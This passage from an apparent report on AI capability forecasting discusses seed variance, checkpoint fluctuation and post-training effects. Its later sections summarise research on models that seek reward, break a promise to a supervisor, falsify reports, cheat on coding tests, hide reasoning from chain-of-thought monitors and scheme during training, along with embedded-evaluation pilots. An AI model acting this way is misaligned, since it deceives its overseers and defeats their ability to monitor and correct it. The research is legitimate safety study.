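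Chance can even make average accuracy fall as models get larger. When Zhao and colleagues widened the counting models, average accuracy first fell and then rose. The successful runs kept improving with width, so the average fell because runs temporarily became less likely to succeed.

In another experiment, the seed affected larger models more than smaller ones. The researchers trained models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fit both a rule that moves the first auxiliary verb to the front and a rule that moves the main one. They tested the models on sentences such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where only the second rule gives correct English. With one mixture of training text, models with three layers clustered around 70% accuracy. Most models with six layers reached 100%, but some scored 0% because they consistently applied the wrong rule.

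### Repeated runs of a pretrained model

Training a large language model from scratch 80 times would cost far too much, so Zhao and colleagues approximated this with Qwen2.5-0.5B, an already trained model with half a billion parameters. For each mixture of news text and MMLU questions they tested, they made 80 copies of the model, replaced each copy's last attention layer and output layer with random numbers, and continued training it on that mixture.

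When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies scored close to 0%. Guessing would give 25%, so these models failed to answer in the required format. When the questions made up 10%, the copies split into one cluster near 0% and another at or above 25%. When they made up more than 20%, every copy scored around 25% or higher. The clusters persisted when the researchers measured loss on the answers instead of accuracy, and a statistical test gave strong evidence against a single cluster (*p* < 0.001). The distribution of training loss across copies, by contrast, had one smooth hump.

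This last contrast weakens the case for matching models by loss. Two runs with the same recipe, size and average loss can fall into different clusters on a particular task, so average loss doesn't fully capture the seed's effect on the score.

However, reinitialization only approximates separate training. All 80 copies inherited their other layers from one pretraining run, so the experiment leaves out any differences that would have arisen earlier. The copies also had to recover from the reinitialization, which ordinary training never requires. The two clusters differ mainly in whether the copies relearned the answer format, which is closer to a difference in elicitation than in knowledge.

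Unequal training also weakens the comparison of sizes. With 10% MMLU questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B consistently matched or exceeded guessing, whereas the smaller model's results had split. But the researchers report training the larger model for five passes through the data and the smaller one for two, which may explain some of the difference.

### A ladder with one run per size

An invented example shows how often luck alone would produce a convincing jump. Suppose a developer trains one model at each of four sizes, and the probability that a model acquires some ability by the end of training is 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, from the smallest size to the largest. The table gives the chance of each pattern of models having or lacking the ability.

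| Pattern from smallest to largest | Probability (rounded) |
|---|---|
| One clean jump, at the second size | 15% |
| One clean jump, at the third size | 34% |
| One clean jump, at the fourth size | 23% |
| A larger model fails where a smaller one succeeded | 25% |
| All four succeed or all four fail | 4% |

About 71% of such ladders show one clean jump, even though the underlying probability rises without a jump. The jump's position varies by chance, so two developers who each built a ladder and saw a clean jump would place it at the same size only about 37% of the time. In the quarter of ladders where the results go up and down, a developer might well look for a fault in the largest model that failed.

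Published error bars often leave out variation between training seeds. Yan and Guo (2026), in *Chinese Decision*, compare models with 0.8, 2 and 4 billion parameters that choose among given answers to a question. On legal questions, the largest model beat the middle one by 8.5 points, and the uncertainty interval excluded zero. They calculated the interval by resampling test questions, and they state that every comparison rests on single training runs. The interval therefore supports the claim that these two models differ, but it doesn't show that the same gap would appear with other seeds. Repeated attempts by one model have the same limitation. GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes on the Zero Energy network came from one trained model, so they don't show how a second training run with the same recipe would have turned out.

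The example can be extended to timing. Suppose that a model without the ability has the same chance of acquiring it at every step, and never loses it afterwards. If the probability of having it by the end of the run is *P*, the probability of having it after a fraction *x* of the run is

1 − (1 − *P*)^*x*

At the largest size, where *P* is 0.9, half of all runs would have the ability by 30% of the way through. A tenth would have it within the first 5%, and another tenth would still lack it at the end. At the third size, half would have it only after about 76% of the run. The smallest model would need a run 6.6 times as long to have a 50% chance of gaining the ability. Under this assumption, the ability rarely appears at some sizes because it usually takes longer to develop than the run lasts. The assumption can't be right for models too small to learn the task at all, such as the one-layer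 counters.

### When abilities arrive during a run

Testing whether real models behave like this requires many training runs at several model sizes, all with saved checkpoints. The smaller Pythia models meet this requirement. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) used ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They defined each task by a single prompt. In one, the model sees the digits from 1 to 9, then the digits from 1 to 8, and has to continue with 9. They counted a model as having the ability if its most probable prediction was the correct token, and looked for the first checkpoint in each run that passed.

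All ten runs at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million passed by the end, but some of the smaller models never did. Runs of the same size acquired the ability at widely varying steps, and larger models acquired it earlier on average. The same tendencies appeared on three more tasks, including one in which the model must name the person who receives something in a sentence about two people. These results fit the invented example well, because larger models acquired the abilities more often and sooner.

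In the runs that Baherwani and colleagues plot, the probability of the right token stayed very low until it jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints. For most of training, checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart, or 0.7% of the run. Probability is continuous, so all-or-nothing scoring can't explain the jump. Some earlier progress may have been missed, though, since a rise from one in a million to one in a thousand is almost invisible on a graph of probability.

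Baherwani and colleagues then looked for what had changed inside the model. For each token, each of a transformer's many attention heads gives a weight to that token and every earlier one, then passes on a mixture of their information in those proportions. A head's output is the product *SV*, where *S* holds the weights and *V* the information. The researchers ran the prompt through the first checkpoint that had the ability and recorded each head's weights, *S*′. They then ran it through the previous checkpoint, replacing *S* with *S*′ in one head at a time and changing nothing else. After excluding heads that had only shifted more weight to the prompt's first token, they kept the 16 whose replaced weights most increased the probability of the right token.

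Replacing the attention weights in these heads together recovered most of the gain and enabled the older checkpoint to do the task. The checkpoint therefore already had much of what it needed, but its heads attended to the wrong tokens. In the repetition task, one important head had learned to attend to the previous token and another to the token to be copied. The recovery is probably somewhat exaggerated because the researchers chose the heads by their effect on the same prompt. The test is still much stronger evidence than a correlation because it changes the attention weights directly.

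Experiments with artificial data suggest why the timing is so random. Baherwani and colleagues trained small transformers to predict how rows of coloured cells change under simple rules, where each new cell depends on only three cells in the previous row. The models took longer to find the relevant three in longer rows, and with 512 cells they made no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers nudged the attention weights towards the right cells, the initial plateau lasted only about 100 steps. Adding more heads also helped, perhaps because each head searches independently, so having more makes an early success more likely. During such a plateau, even the loss on the task hardly changes, so a finer metric would give no warning of the coming gain.

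The single-prompt method is limited because different prompts within a task became solvable at different points in the same run. The score on a benchmark with hundreds of questions could therefore rise smoothly even if the model went abruptly from wrong to right on each one. Different copying prompts also shared only some of their heads. In the 410-million-parameter models, the sets of 16 heads for different copying prompts had on average 23% of their combined members in common, compared with about 5% by chance.

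How this applies to a dangerous capability depends on the skills it requires. If a network intrusion requires several skills and a model acquires each one abruptly, the model will succeed only once it has the last one. But Baherwani and colleagues studied elementary skills in models with fewer than a billion parameters, and they leave open whether larger models acquire more sophisticated abilities in the same way.

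### Scores that rise and fall

Baherwani and colleagues assumed that once a model learns to answer a prompt, it keeps answering it correctly, and this held true on their own tasks. Models' answers to ordinary benchmark questions are less stable. In *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025) followed seven models with 150 million to 13 billion parameters through training on Japanese, English and code. They tested every saved checkpoint, more than 500 for each of the larger models and about 1,000 for each of the smaller ones.

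Scores improved in the long run, but in eight of nine task categories they kept rising and falling from one checkpoint to the next, even late in training. The answers to many questions alternated between right and wrong. The scoring may be part of the reason, since a small shift in probabilities can change the answer when two options are almost tied.

Nishida and colleagues compared model sizes by averaging the absolute change in score between neighbouring checkpoints over the last fifth of each run. They found no consistent relation to model size, so a forecaster can't assume that larger models have steadier scores. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the multiple-choice score had a standard deviation of 2.9 points over that period. If the fluctuations were independent, two checkpoints of equal underlying ability would differ by more than four points about a third of the time. The average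 over all eight unstable categories had a standard deviation of only 0.6 points.

These fluctuations bias any search for the first checkpoint above a threshold. Suppose a model's underlying score stays one standard deviation below the threshold. Each checkpoint then has about a 16% chance of passing by luck, and the chance that at least one of ten passes is about 82%. A developer who wants an early alarm may accept these false positives, but a researcher who wants to know when the ability appeared will tend to date it too early. Nishida and colleagues found that averaging the parameters of neighbouring checkpoints reduced the fluctuations and slightly raised the scores.

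Fluctuation can also reverse the apparent effect of a training method. In *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) studied a short warm-up in which models learn to match artificial brackets before they see ordinary text. For 12 combinations of model size and data mixture, they measured the warm-up's effect at the last checkpoint and its average over six checkpoints from the second half of training. On BLiMP, which tests whether a model can tell which of two sentences is grammatical, the two measurements had opposite signs in half of the combinations. In one, the warm-up seemed to help by 2.9 points at the last checkpoint but hurt by 0.3 points when averaged over the six. The effect on the average score across ten ordinary benchmarks did not change sign in any combination.

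Yamaguchi and colleagues were measuring the effect of the warm-up, but their figures for models without it show that the same problem affects comparisons of size. Between 500 million and 3 billion parameters, these models' averaged BLiMP score changed by −1.3, −0.5, +0.3 and +0.6 points on the four data mixtures. The two ways of measuring the warm-up's effect differed by 1.5 points on average, more than any of these changes. A cross-size comparison on this test that used only final checkpoints could therefore easily show an improvement or decline that wasn't real.

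### Differences that seeds do not explain

Chance doesn't explain every irregularity between sizes. *Evidence-Type Competition* (Xun, 2026) compares models with about 25 million and 930 million parameters on an artificial problem about cause and effect. In each of 50 invented worlds, raising one quantity raises another, but a hidden factor makes the two look negatively related in ordinary observations. The model receives a few observations and a few experimental results, then predicts the effect of an intervention. If it relies too much on the observations, it gets the direction wrong.

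The smaller model got the direction wrong in 19 of the 50 worlds. With two other seeds it did so in 18 and 19, mostly in the same worlds, and the predicted effects in individual worlds correlated at *r* = 0.87 between two of the seeds. The larger model had a similar error rate, getting the direction wrong in 14 of the 44 worlds where it gave usable answers, but its predictions were almost unrelated to the smaller model's (rank correlation 0.08). It gave usable answers in 17 of the worlds that the smaller model got wrong, and got six of those wrong too, about as many as expected by chance. A graph of error rate against model size would have been nearly flat and would not have shown that the two models' predictions were almost unrelated.

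Results for the small models vary far too little between seeds to explain such a reshuffling, so the difference is probably tied to size or training settings. But Xun reports no second seed for the larger model, whose results might vary more from run to run. The larger model also had half the learning rate, and its predicted effects were weaker, which makes their ranking noisier.

The predictions of one of the small models also changed direction during training. At first they tended to have the right sign, with an average effect of 0.17 on a scale where 1 is the true size. Over four evaluations after step 12,000 of 20,000, the average fell to −0.27. The finished model's score alone did not show that an earlier checkpoint had done better.

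## Changes during fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Most of the evidence so far comes from pretraining, but a model that can work for two days to break into a network has also gone through post-training. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning each have their own data, compute and trajectory. They make model size an even less reliable guide to capabilities, because they can change a model greatly without changing its parameter count or the number of tokens it was pretrained on.

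### What pretraining compute leaves out

Reinforcement learning doesn't add to a model's pretraining compute, so on a graph of capability against pretraining compute, a whole run is a vertical line. Over that run, a model could go from failing every intrusion to completing most of them.

Comparing finished models does not separate the gains from pretraining from the gains from reinforcement learning. Suppose each tenfold increase in pretraining compute adds 10 points to a test score, each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute adds 8, and the two effects add up. If a developer's next model uses ten times the pretraining compute and a hundred times the reinforcement learning compute, its score rises by 26 points. A forecaster who knows only the pretraining compute will attribute all 26 points to it and overestimate how fast the ability grows during pretraining by a factor of 2.6.

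Adding the two kinds of compute doesn't solve the problem, because an operation may improve an ability much more in one stage than in the other. Developers also rarely publish how they divide the total between the stages. Qi and colleagues trained the EvoLM models from scratch partly because studies of post-training often start from other people's models, without strictly controlling the models' size or training data.

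Their results also show that the effects of the training stages don't simply add up. Reinforcement learning helped more when a model had seen more mathematical text earlier in training. If a model had seen none, reinforcement learning could make its majority answer less accurate than it was after fine-tuning alone. The benefit was smaller for models already fine-tuned for many passes through the data. So a small model's improvement from reinforcement learning is a poor guide to a large model's, unless the earlier stages also match.

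Loss can't be used in place of compute at this stage. Across EvoLM's post-trained models, perplexity on held-out text had almost no correlation with test accuracy. The scores that a separate model gave to their answers correlated with accuracy much more strongly, at roughly 0.62 to 0.84 on most tests.

### When more pretraining makes later training less effective

A longer pretraining run can make a model perform worse after fine-tuning, as Springer and colleagues (2025) reported in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. After instruction tuning, an OLMo model with one billion parameters did more than 2% worse on several standard benchmarks when it had been pretrained on 3 trillion tokens rather than 2.3 trillion. They attribute the decline to growing sensitivity, meaning that the same change to the parameters disturbs more of what the model has learned after prolonged pretraining.

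Qi and colleagues object to studies of this kind because intermediate checkpoints have unfinished learning-rate schedules. That doesn't obviously explain this result, since an unfinished schedule would normally worsen the performance of the earlier checkpoint, which did better. Their own models, all with finished schedules, show a weaker version of the effect. The table gives percentages for three one-billion-parameter models given the same training after pretraining. The tests outside mathematics cover code, logic, tables and common sense.

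| Pretraining tokens | Benchmarks after pretraining | Mathematics after reinforcement learning, 16 tries | Other tests after reinforcement learning, 16 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 billion | 51.9 | 45.4 | 65.3 |
| 160 billion | 52.3 | 45.1 | 64.9 |
| 320 billion | 52.5 | 49.0 | 62.6 |

The fall in the last column doesn't appear in the benchmarks taken after pretraining. But the fall is small, each row covers a single pretrained model, and mathematics improved over the same range. This is enough evidence to warn that more pretraining doesn't guarantee a better finished model, but not enough to establish a general decline.

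### Reinforcement learning measured in two ways

Whether a model appears to improve during reinforcement learning can depend on how many tries it gets at each problem. Qi and colleagues took one fine-tuned model and trained copies of it on the same 100,000 problems for 1 to 32 epochs, or passes through the set. Accuracy with a single answer peaked at around 8 to 16 epochs and then levelled off. The share of problems solved at least once in 16 tries fell sharply after four epochs, while single-answer accuracy was still rising.

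An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each of ten problems on any try. On average, it solves 10% of them with one try each and about 81% with 16. Further training then makes it solve three of the problems 90% of the time and the other seven never. Its score rises to 27% with one try but falls to 30% with 16 tries.

Qi and colleagues conclude that extended reinforcement learning mainly makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve. Judging by their figures, this applies to the later part of the training. In the suite's main comparison, reinforcement learning raised the same model's success rate within 16 tries from 34.5% to 45.1%, so it first widened the range of problems the model could solve.

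The right measure of a dangerous capability depends on the attacker's situation. An attacker who can try an exploit many times on a private copy of the target needs only one success, so success within many tries matters most. But if the first failure would alert the defenders, the attacker needs a model that succeeds on its first try.

The EvoLM models came from separate runs of different lengths rather than from checkpoints of one run. This probably matters little, because the learning rate stayed constant after a warmup over the first tenth of each run. EvoLM also varied the number of problems, and accuracy dropped drastically at 350,000 and 400,000. In the last steps of training, these models had learned to write much longer answers, which often exceeded their length limit. A checkpoint from before those steps would probably have looked more capable than the finished model.

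### Abilities and propensities

Post-training changes both a model's abilities, meaning what it can do under favourable conditions, and its propensities, meaning what it tends to do when it has several options. Many test scores reflect both. A model that refuses hacking requests will fail a hacking test whatever its ability, so AISI switched off the safeguards before testing Astra. A short round of fine-tuning can make a model start or stop refusing requests while leaving its knowledge nearly intact, so propensities are even harder to predict from model size than abilities are.

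Different stages of training affect how well developers can monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, for signs of harmful plans. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines two abilities that could undermine this monitoring. The first, solving problems without written reasoning, improves as the pretrained model's perplexity falls and with some architecture changes. The second is controlling what the written reasoning shows, and reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase it. A forecaster who compared only pretrained models could predict unwritten reasoning fairly well but would learn little about models' control over their written reasoning.

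draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gathers further evidence that a pretrained model's perplexity strongly correlates with what its fine-tuned version can do without written reasoning. This seems to conflict with the near-zero correlation in EvoLM, but the two comparisons differ. Qi and colleagues measured perplexity after post-training, whereas draganover uses the perplexity of the model before it.

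Model size and training seemed to have opposite effects on models' control over their written reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that larger models in two open families had somewhat more control, but that control fell quickly with more post-training. Someone who had compared only sizes would have expected control to rise. By November, OpenAI had found that reinforcement learning can also increase control, so the effect apparently depends on the kind of post-training. Neither result shows how often a model hides its reasoning without being told to, which is a propensity. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for how well monitoring works.

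### Following a propensity through one run

The most detailed published evidence on a propensity within a large training run concerns reward-seeking, in which a model acts on what it believes its grader rewards. When the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeking model behaves just like one that follows the developer's wishes. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) distinguished between these two kinds of model by changing what models believed about the grader.

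They generated thousands of fictional memos, articles and papers and fine-tuned a model on them. In one version, the documents described a grader that prefers one coding style and users who prefer another. A second copy of the model learned the reverse. The documents described only these preferences, never how AI models behave, so the model couldn't simply imitate them. If *R*₁ is how often the first copy uses the style its grader prefers, and *R*₂ is how often the second copy uses that same style, which its grader dislikes, the measure is

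gap = log(*R*₁/(1 − *R*₁)) − log(*R*₂/(1 − *R*₂))

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. Højmark and colleagues used two opposing parties because a model that learns only about the grader might infer that users want what the grader wants.

They compared the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and fictional EU regulations in pairs, which gives six pairs. For each pair they tested three choices of style, such as single or double quotation marks, in both directions, so each checkpoint had 36 fine-tuned copies. They used four checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 and tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training, so its last checkpoint is not the o3 that OpenAI released.

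On average across the tasks, the gap in favour of the grader over each of the other three parties grew from early to late checkpoints, while the gaps among those three stayed small. The increase was clearest on short Python problems and on a task involving a promise. The evidence from two other sets was mixed.

The researchers then applied the method to honesty. In the promise task, a model promises a supervisor not to use an editing tool, then finds it needs the tool to finish. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the opposite. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

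| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A test that measured only how often the late checkpoint breaks promises could have produced almost any rate, depending on what the model believed about its grader. The early checkpoint's behaviour depended much less on this belief. A second task, in which the model can falsify a regulatory report, showed the same pattern.

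All the checkpoints come from one pretraining run, so differences in size or pretraining data can't explain the change. A more serious alternative explanation is that later checkpoints learn the documents better. The small gaps between the other parties don't rule this out, because a model with no preference between users and leadership would show no gap however well it had learned the documents. Højmark and colleagues checked this explanation and several others, and judged that none accounts for the results.

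They also tested the method on models with known tendencies, and it mostly identified which party a model had learned to please. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two of the models to cheat on coding tests. Compared with the unmodified versions, the average difference in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 points in one and from 2 to 15 in the other.

Simpler measures might have missed the trend. On another set of tests, two checkpoints from the o3 run reasoned openly about a grader in 30% to 32% of cases and acted to please it in 39% to 42%, so neither rate can have changed much between the checkpoints.

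The rise comes from a single run and mostly short tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it with checkpoints of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. Olmo's training may not encourage reward-seeking the way o3's did. But Højmark and colleagues had warned that a negative result on a new model could also mean that the documents had not worked as intended. Together, the two studies show that reward-seeking can grow during reinforcement learning, but not how often it does.

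### Why a trait spreads

Reinforcement learning makes rewarded behaviour more common, so a trait that tends to accompany high rewards can spread even if nobody intended to reward it. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make traits more or less common, and tests it on several training pipelines and models.

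A standard simplified model, separate from their framework, gives the basic idea. Let *q* be the share of a model's attempts that show a trait. Let *R*₁ be the average reward of those attempts, *R*₀ the average reward of the rest, and η the speed of learning. Then

rate of change of *q* = η*q*(1 − *q*)(*R*₁ − *R*₀)

If the difference in reward stays constant, *q* follows an S-curve. A trait that starts in 0.1% of attempts reaches only 1% after a third of the time it needs to reach 50%. For much of that time, an evaluator who samples a few dozen attempts would probably miss it. The trait can become common without any change in what the model can do.

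Højmark and colleagues expect continued reinforcement learning to make models rely more on tracking the grader's preferences, because that strategy scores well in many environments. If so, the variety of the training should matter as well as its length. Suppose a trick raises the reward by 0.5 in one environment and does nothing elsewhere, while tracking the grader's preferences raises it by 0.02 everywhere. In training on that one environment alone, the trick adds 25 times as much reward as tracking does. If the same amount of training is spread evenly over 100 environments, the trick's average gain falls to 0.005, a quarter of the gain from tracking. A newer model might therefore be more inclined to seek reward because its training was more varied, and someone comparing finished models could mistake this for an effect of size.

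### The case for examining training runs

If propensities change during training, tests of the finished model may not be enough. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives several reasons. Some of the worst risks may arise while a developer's own staff use a model, and many depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model. A model may also recognise that it is being tested.

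A more specific argument concerns scheming, which Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) describes as the covert, strategic pursuit of goals the developers didn't intend. It runs as follows:

1. A scheming model can pass the final tests only if it misbehaves solely where oversight is weak and its reasoning doesn't give it away.
2. It would have to acquire this skill in training, since reasoning on the spot is unlikely to supply both a stable goal and an accurate picture of how the developer monitors it.
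3. While still unskilled, it would sometimes misbehave in plain sight, and it would write out reasoning that it later learns to leave unwritten.
4. Further training would remove these signs. Graders would penalise the visible misbehaviour, pressure for short answers would discourage written reasoning, and developers might add data that makes alarming reasoning look better.
5. Intermediate checkpoints and training records would therefore contain evidence that the finished model lacks.
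6. Outsiders should examine this evidence, because developers have little commercial reason to search for a hidden problem and can't easily prove to others that they found none.

If the argument is right, comparing finished models would miss the behaviour no matter how many sizes were included. But its proponents think it only somewhat more likely than not that scheming would be detectable during training and much harder to detect afterwards. They are more confident that visible misbehaviour would fade than that written evidence would. They also concede that scheming that arose in pretraining would probably go unnoticed during the run as well. Reliable methods for reading a model's goals from its internal workings would, they accept, make the argument unnecessary.

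The evidence supports the third premise better than the fourth. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that early versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated in writing about what a grader would check. Nobody has shown a model that schemed visibly midway through a run and hid its scheming by the end. In the o3 run, the model tended to side with the grader more at the late checkpoint than at the early one.

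One objection is that a bad habit in the middle of a run doesn't matter if training really removes it. Proponents accept this for habits that are easy to test for, such as using slurs, and limit their case to behaviour that is hard to rule out in the finished model. Searching through many noisy checkpoints also risks false alarms.

Outside evaluation may burden developers less than it seems, since outsiders can work while the training continues and needn't delay a release. The developer's need for secrecy is a harder problem. Training data is valuable mainly in bulk, so evaluators could inspect it on the developer's own computers without being able to copy much of it. But an evaluator could reveal an important algorithm in a few sentences, and only a confidentiality agreement protects against that.

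The methods are also unproven. Evaluators have no confirmed case of a scheming model to practise on. They need access to develop good methods, but developers hesitate to give it to evaluators who don't already have good methods. Proponents suggest starting with tests that developers run on their own checkpoints, or with old training runs, where secrecy matters less.

Access has since begun to widen. According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), leading AI companies committed in September to giving outside evaluators employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Transluce's *Announcing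 an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a separate six-week pilot in which the research organisation's staff are to review OpenAI's own alignment tests of post-trained models.

Apollo's pilot is the closest to a training-run assessment. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will study whether training encourages models to subvert their developers' controls, whether tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo may publicly describe the limits on its work. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might prevent a definite finding. If Apollo finds no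 sign of subversion, how reassuring that is will depend on which parts of training its staff could examine.

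## Designs that combine several sizes with repeated measurement

Evaluators with access to a developer's checkpoints still have to decide which models to test and how often. Researchers who study human development face a similar choice, and one of their solutions combines cross-sectional and follow-up studies.

### Overlapping groups

In a cross-sequential design, researchers recruit several age groups at once and follow each for a limited time. Suppose they start with people aged 20, 30, 40 and 50 and test everyone at the start, after five years and after ten. The study then covers ages 20 to 60, although nobody takes part for more than a decade. Neighbouring groups overlap, because the youngest group is 30 at its last test and the next group was 30 at its first. If the two groups score alike at 30, the researchers have some reason to join the segments into one curve. If they don't, the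 cause is something other than age, possibly a cohort effect, a change in conditions over the decade, or the practice that the younger group got from two earlier tests.

For AI models, each training run corresponds to an age group, and tokens or compute correspond to age. The full design includes several model sizes, several planned run lengths for each size, and several seeds for each combination of size and length, with checkpoints saved along every run.

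| Comparison | What stays fixed | What the difference reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints of one run | Size, planned length, seed | Tokens and schedule position together |
| Finished runs of different lengths | Size | Tokens |
| A finished run and a checkpoint of a longer run | Size, tokens | Schedule position |
| Finished runs of different sizes | Tokens | Size |
| Runs with different seeds | Everything else | Chance |

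All but the first and last comparisons also include some chance variation, which is why the grid needs repeated seeds.

Training every combination of four sizes, three lengths and three seeds would take 36 runs, but a developer can use less compute. If the three lengths are 1, 2 and 4 units, separate runs use 7 units of training. A single long run with a constant learning rate, plus a short finishing branch at each of the two earlier points, needs about 4.3. Extra seeds take the least compute at small sizes. If each model is about three times the size of the one before and gets three times the data, the largest of the four uses nearly 90% of the compute, and nine extra seeds at each of the two smallest sizes add only about 11%. The developer would still have to guess how much a large model's results vary with the seed.

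### Separating the two slopes

A standard regression for repeated measurements estimates the two relations side by side:

score = *a* + *b*_W(*x* − model mean of *x*) + *b*_B(model mean of *x*) + model effect + error

Each score belongs to one checkpoint of one model. *x* is the base-10 logarithm of the compute used up to that checkpoint, so adding 1 to *x* means ten times the compute. The model mean of *x* is its average over all the tested checkpoints of that model. The within-run slope, *b*_W, is the number of points a model gains when its own compute grows tenfold. The between-model slope, *b*_B, is the difference in average score between models whose average *x* differs by 1. The intercept, *a*, sets the overall level. The model effect is how far all of one model's scores lie above or below the general pattern, perhaps because of its random seed. The error is the deviation that remains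 at a single checkpoint.

If the two slopes have the same value *b*, the model mean cancels out and the equation shrinks to

score = *a* + *bx* + model effect + error

When *b*_W = *b*_B, checkpoints and finished models lie on one line, apart from each model's own effect. Anyone who infers the course of a training run from a graph comparing model sizes is assuming that *b*_W = *b*_B and that the model effects are small.

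The next table gives invented scores for three models, each tested three times over the last tenfold increase in its compute.

| Model | First test | Second test | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10 at *x* = 20 | 12 at *x* = 20.5 | 14 at *x* = 21 |
| Medium | 20 at *x* = 21 | 22 at *x* = 21.5 | 24 at *x* = 22 |
| Large | 30 at *x* = 22 | 32 at *x* = 22.5 | 34 at *x* = 23 |

Every model gains 4 points as its compute grows tenfold, so *b*_W is 4. The models' average scores are 12, 22 and 32 at average *x* values of 20.5, 21.5 and 22.5, so *b*_B is 10. With *a* = −193, the equation fits all nine scores exactly.

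A forecaster who has only the finished models' scores of 14, 24 and 34 fits a line with a slope of 10. The line predicts that a fourth model finishing at *x* = 24 will score 44, which is right if the pattern continues. But the line is badly wrong about how the large model's score changed during training. It gives a score of 24 at *x* = 22, where the model scored 30. Suppose that a score of 29 marks the point of danger. The forecaster expects the large model to reach it at *x* = 22.5, almost a third of the way through training, but the model had passed it by the first test, a tenth of the way through. If its score had risen at the same rate before that test, it passed 29 at *x* = 21.75, and the forecast is too late by a factor of 5.6 in compute. The forecaster also expects the last tenfold increase in compute to add 10 points, when it adds 4.

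A forecast based on finished models can also be too early. This would have happened in the earlier example with the Chinchilla formula, where the larger model was behind the smaller one at equal compute and caught up later.

The best straight line through all nine scores, ignoring which model each came from, has a slope of 8.8. This slope describes neither the runs nor the differences between models, and a different mix of checkpoints would change it. This is one way a fitted trend can depend on the choice of checkpoints, as it did in the Gemstones suite.

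The precision of the regression slope *b*_B depends on the number of models, so a thousand checkpoints from three models still give only three points for estimating it. The estimate also depends on when in its run each model was tested. If an analyst drops the first two tests of the large model and weights the models equally, *b*_B falls from 10 to about 8.7, though no score has changed. The analyst should therefore test every model over the same span of its run.

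Assuming the same within-run slope for every model size may also be unrealistic. In EvoLM, doubling the pretraining tokens from 80 to 160 billion raised the fine-tuned mathematics score by 0.7 points at one billion parameters and by 10.7 points at four billion. A bad run may explain part of that gap, but an analyst would still want to give each size its own slope. Analysts also need to convert success rates near 0% or 100% to log-odds before fitting a line, because a straight line can describe the raw rates only over a short range.

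### What the public suites can separate

Held and colleagues distinguish suites that vary the number of parameters, such as Pythia, from suites that branch off a long training run, such as Gemstones, and from ladders that increase model size and data together. They trained 255 models of their own, dividing fixed amounts of compute between size and data in different ways. The table compares seven suites.

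| Suite | Sizes (parameters) | Checkpoints | Seeds | Finished schedules | Post-training | What it can't separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia and PolyPythias | 14 million to 12 billion | 154 per run | 10 at five sizes up to 410 million | At the end of each run | None | Tokens from schedule position |
| Gemstones | 22 models, 50 million to 2 billion | Over 4,000 | 1 | Branches up to 100 billion tokens | None | Size or shape from chance |
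| EvoLM | 0.5, 1 and 4 billion | Mainly final models | 1 | Every main model | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Size from chance |
| DataDecide | More than ten sizes up to 1 billion, on 25 datasets | Throughout each run | 3 | All three seeds at 1 billion | None | Size from amount of data, in finished models |
| Olmicro | Five, 275 million to 2.7 billion | 1,707 | 1 | At the end of each stage | None released | Size from amount of data, in finished models |
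| Olmo 3 | 7 and 32 billion | In all three pretraining stages | 1 | At the end of training | Several lines from one base model | Size from chance |
| Delphi | Up to 25 billion | Public | Several for some models | Separate runs of planned length | One public reinforcement learning run | Size from amount of data, where both grow |

Pythia is still the best choice for studying how chance affects training. *PolyPythias* (2025), which introduced the repeated runs, found training largely stable, with some exceptions. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) drops any Pythia run whose loss on recent text is more than 0.01 nats per byte above the median, leaving six runs at 14 million parameters and nine at 31 million. Dropping these runs is sensible when studying typical training, but a study of when abilities appear should keep them, because late or failed learning is part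 of what it measures.

Pythia's models are also weak by current standards. According to PyTorchKR's *Olmicro* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, even the largest model scores at chance on MMLU and below 5% on GSM8K. Analysts can't use the suite to study the onset of an ability that none of its models acquires.

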